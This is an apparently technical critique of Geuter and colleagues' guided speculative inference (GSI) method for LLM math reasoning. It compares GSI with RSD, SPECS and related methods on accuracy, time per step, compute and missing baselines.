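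The target model may be more accurate, with no extra compute, if it always chooses its most likely token instead of sampling. Geuter and colleagues sampled from the 7-billion-parameter target model at a temperature of 0.7, and it solved 80.0% of MATH500. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, the same model solved 83.2% by always choosing its most likely token. GSI needed 64 candidates per step to reach 83.4%. The two papers may have used different prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the GSI experiments lack an obvious baseline, which is a single answer made of the model's most likely tokens.

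### Against RSD and SPECS

GSI was more accurate than RSD at every N, by 1 to 2 points on Qwen2.5-Math and by 4 to 6 points on Qwen3. GSI took longer than RSD at the same N, but on Qwen3, GSI with one draft matched the accuracy of RSD with 64 drafts, in a tenth of the time.

The comparison is less favourable to GSI on Qwen2.5-Math. RSD with four drafts solved 57.8% of problems in 3.3 seconds, while GSI with one draft solved 54.4% in 2.9 seconds. RSD also scored higher on some benchmarks, including MMLU-STEM, where it reached 46.1% against GSI's 42.8% at N = 1.

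These tests also seem to understate RSD. Liao and colleagues reported 83.2% on MATH500 for RSD with the same two Qwen2.5-Math models, the same PRM, the same threshold and one draft per step, while Geuter and colleagues' version scored 74.0%. Part of the gap probably comes from sampling instead of taking the most likely token. The GSI experiments also abandoned an attempt when every draft scored below 0.1, which may have contributed if the rule applied to RSD too. At N = 1, one draft below that score would then end the attempt, whereas in the original method the target model would write a replacement. The rule would also hold back GSI at N = 1, so GSI might do better without it.

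The comparison with SPECS, the method of Cemri and colleagues, is weak because Geuter and colleagues did not run SPECS. No code was public at the time, so they compared their results with the numbers in the SPECS paper. GSI was ahead on MATH500 by 11.5 points with 4 candidates and 2.9 points with 16, and behind on OlympiadBench by 1.6 and 3.2 points. Three problems affect these numbers:

- The GSI paper states that both methods used the same Qwen2.5-Math models, but SPECS used general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the specialised 7-billion-parameter model was 5.8 points better on MATH500 than the general-purpose one.
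- SPECS used a different PRM and random sets of 100 problems, where GSI used 500.
- The revised SPECS paper reports 77.0% and 81.0% on MATH500, which reduces GSI's lead to 4.2 and 1.2 points. Both leads are smaller than the difference between the target models.

The code for SPECS is now public, so a direct test is possible.

SPECS does better than GSI when the comparison allows different values of N. On MATH500, it solved 77.0% of problems in 9.8 seconds with 4 candidates, while beam search with 16 candidates from the target model solved 75.5% in 21.3 seconds. However, the reported comparisons start at 4 candidates and leave out a single answer from the target model. Liao and colleagues measured 77.4% for a single answer from the same model on all 500 problems, so SPECS might face the same problem as GSI.

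### Where the time goes

A simple formula reproduces GSI's time per step:

time with the draft model + (share of drafts rejected) × time with the target model

Both times are for soft best-of-N with the same N and include scoring. For Qwen2.5-Math with four candidates, the formula gives 0.32 + 0.233 × 0.57 = 0.45 seconds, compared with a measured 0.43. Across all nine timed settings, it is within about 0.08 seconds of the measurement. Since the formula is this close without counting the time the target model spends reading the drafts, that time must be short.

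By this formula, GSI saves time per step only if the ratio of the draft model's time to the target model's is smaller than the share of drafts accepted. On Qwen3 with N = 4, the ratio is 0.46 and GSI accepts 88% of drafts, so the saving is large. On Qwen2.5-Math with N = 256, the ratio is 0.93 and GSI accepts 94%, so it saves almost no time.

The fraction rises with N because the PRM has to score every candidate, whichever model wrote it. Geuter and colleagues note that their PRM takes up a significant part of the running time, and their tables allow a rough estimate of how much. With 256 candidates on Qwen2.5-Math, replacing the target model with the draft model shortens a step by only 0.42 seconds. If the target model takes at least twice as long as the draft model to write the candidates, the draft model takes at most 0.42 seconds. At least 5.0 of the 5.9 seconds per step, or 86%, must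 then go to scoring and other work that both versions share. With 64 candidates, the same reasoning gives about half.

Some of this may be software overhead rather than scoring. Geuter and colleagues found that the model-serving software sometimes ran faster when they split a large batch into chunks, but they report times only for full batches.

### Would a smaller reward model help?

There is some evidence that a smaller PRM would be good enough. When Liao and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter PRM in RSD with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, average accuracy fell only from 66.1% to 65.9% with the Qwen2.5-Math pair, and from 72.7% to 72.2% with a 72-billion-parameter target model. But in those tests, RSD used the PRM only to accept or reject single drafts. When a PRM chooses the best of many drafts, its mistakes have more chances to affect the result.

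A faster PRM would save about as many seconds per step for soft best-of-N on the target model as for GSI, but the relative speedup would be larger for GSI. As an extreme case, suppose that scoring takes no time and the target model takes four times as long as the draft model to write the same candidates. With Qwen2.5-Math, GSI with four candidates would take about 1.7 seconds per problem, against 2.4 seconds for ordinary sampling from the target model, and would be 1.3 points more accurate. With Qwen3, GSI would take 6 to 8 seconds against 12, but would still be 2.3 points less accurate.

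This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the target model takes four times as long as the draft model. If it takes only twice as long, GSI on Qwen2.5-Math stays slower than ordinary sampling even if scoring takes no time. Four is more plausible than two because the target model is 4.7 times as large. A real PRM would also take some time, so the gain would be smaller than if scoring were instant.

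### Other possible improvements

The PRM and the target model could score the drafts at the same time, but Geuter and colleagues ran them one after the other for simplicity. Judging by the formula above, the target model takes at most about 0.08 seconds per step to read the drafts. Cutting that much from each step would reduce the Qwen3 time with four candidates from 15.0 to about 12.8 seconds. That is slightly faster than ordinary sampling from the target model, but accuracy would still be 2.3 points lower. In most other settings the gain would be too small to measure.

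A larger difference in size between the draft and target models increases the possible time saving. Qwen3's target model is about eight times the size of its draft model, and GSI saved more time with Qwen3 than with Qwen2.5-Math. But GSI also lost more accuracy with Qwen3, because the draft model was much weaker than the target. With one sample per step, the draft model scored 16 points below the target for Qwen3 and about 8 points below for Qwen2.5-Math.

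Geuter and colleagues suggest letting the threshold u vary with N. This would help only if the new settings beat the target model with fewer candidates. The published test of different thresholds compares GSI only with itself, not with the target model.

GSI could also draw different numbers of candidates from the two models, which the paper leaves for later research. For Qwen3, a natural choice would be to draw one draft per step and, if it is rejected, four candidates from the target model. By the formula, this would take only about 0.05 seconds longer per step than GSI with N = 1, and the target model's steps would be better on average.

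### Computation and hardware

Each model in these experiments had its own GPU, so GSI used three GPUs, soft best-of-N on the target model used two, and ordinary sampling needs only one. With Qwen3 and four candidates, GSI took about 45 GPU-seconds per problem and soft best-of-N about 41, counting idle time. Soft best-of-N could also use three GPUs by splitting the candidates between two copies of the target model. This would reduce its waiting time, but Geuter and colleagues did not test it.

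Using the target model alone also takes less arithmetic than GSI, because in GSI the target model has to read every drafted step, which takes about as much arithmetic as writing it. If arithmetic is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and all steps have the same length, GSI with four candidates on Qwen3 needs about 1.3 times the arithmetic of soft best-of-4 on the target model and 5.7 times that of ordinary sampling, not counting the PRM. RSD needs less arithmetic than GSI because its target model never reads rejected drafts, and reads accepted ones only when it has to write a later step.

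The published timings don't cover servers that handle many users' requests at once. These servers have less idle capacity, so GSI's extra arithmetic could make other requests wait longer.

### Later tests

Rowan and Khisti ran the closest thing to an independent test of GSI, using it as their baseline. With only three drafts per step, GSI scored 9 points higher on MATH500 than a single answer from the target model. Geuter and colleagues found a much smaller lead, 81.2% for GSI at N = 4 against 80.0% for ordinary sampling. With 100 problems, part of the difference may be chance.

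More drafts did not help in this test, and with 192 drafts a step took 15 seconds. Rowan and Khisti did not time the target model or run soft best-of-N on it, so we can learn little from their results about accuracy for a given time.

Vanguard, the agent method of Mao and colleagues, uses several drafts and a fallback, as GSI does, but with a different judge. They compared it with a single step from the target model, the comparison in which GSI does poorly. With a 2-billion-parameter draft model and a 27-billion-parameter target, Vanguard was faster on all three kinds of task and more accurate on the same steps.

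| Task | Target model alone | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Phone use | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| Household tasks | 78.3% | 83.7% |

These results suggest that the scheme can beat the target model when the models differ greatly in size and the judge is good. Across 16 combinations of models and tasks, the gain correlated strongly (0.95) with how often at least one of the four drafts was right minus how often the target model was right. The GSI results on OlympiadBench fit this pattern, since the Qwen2.5-Math draft model is about as good as the target there.

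Maheswaran and colleagues plot accuracy against seconds per problem for many thresholds, the kind of evidence missing for GSI. Their method, Arbitrage, beat RSD by the widest margin when the draft model was much weaker than the target. They did not compare it with GSI.

### What nobody has tested

All the published GSI experiments use maths and science questions with checkable answers. Rewards for helpfulness or safety could behave differently. GSI's β of 20 and threshold of 0.5 suit PRM scores between 0 and 1, but the preference reward model that Liao and colleagues used for open-ended prompts gives unbounded scores, so GSI would need new values of both. Li and colleagues tested speculative sampling on human preferences, but their method trains the draft model instead of scoring its steps.

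There is also little evidence for SPECS from outside mathematics. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, SPECS with four candidates took 9.0 seconds per question, compared with 18.6 for beam search on the target model, but its accuracy was 30.8% compared with 34.2%. With 16 candidates, SPECS took about a fifth less time than beam search and was slightly more accurate, at 34.5% compared with 33.3%.

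The largest target model in the GSI experiments has 14 billion parameters. Larger models take longer to generate each token, so there is more time to save. Related methods have worked with larger target models, including one with 72 billion parameters in Liao and colleagues' work on RSD and one with 70 billion in Maheswaran and colleagues' work on Arbitrage. GSI may be harder to scale up than these methods because it can reject correct drafts that the target model would word differently, and such differences might be more common with a much larger target model.

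Geuter and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes long trial reasoning before it answers. Their set-up would not suit such text because it counts any solution over 8,192 tokens or 100 steps as wrong. Long reasoning would offer more steps to draft, but it also contains false starts that the model later corrects. A PRM trained on finished solutions might give these low scores, and GSI would then call the target model to replace steps that were a normal part of the reasoning.
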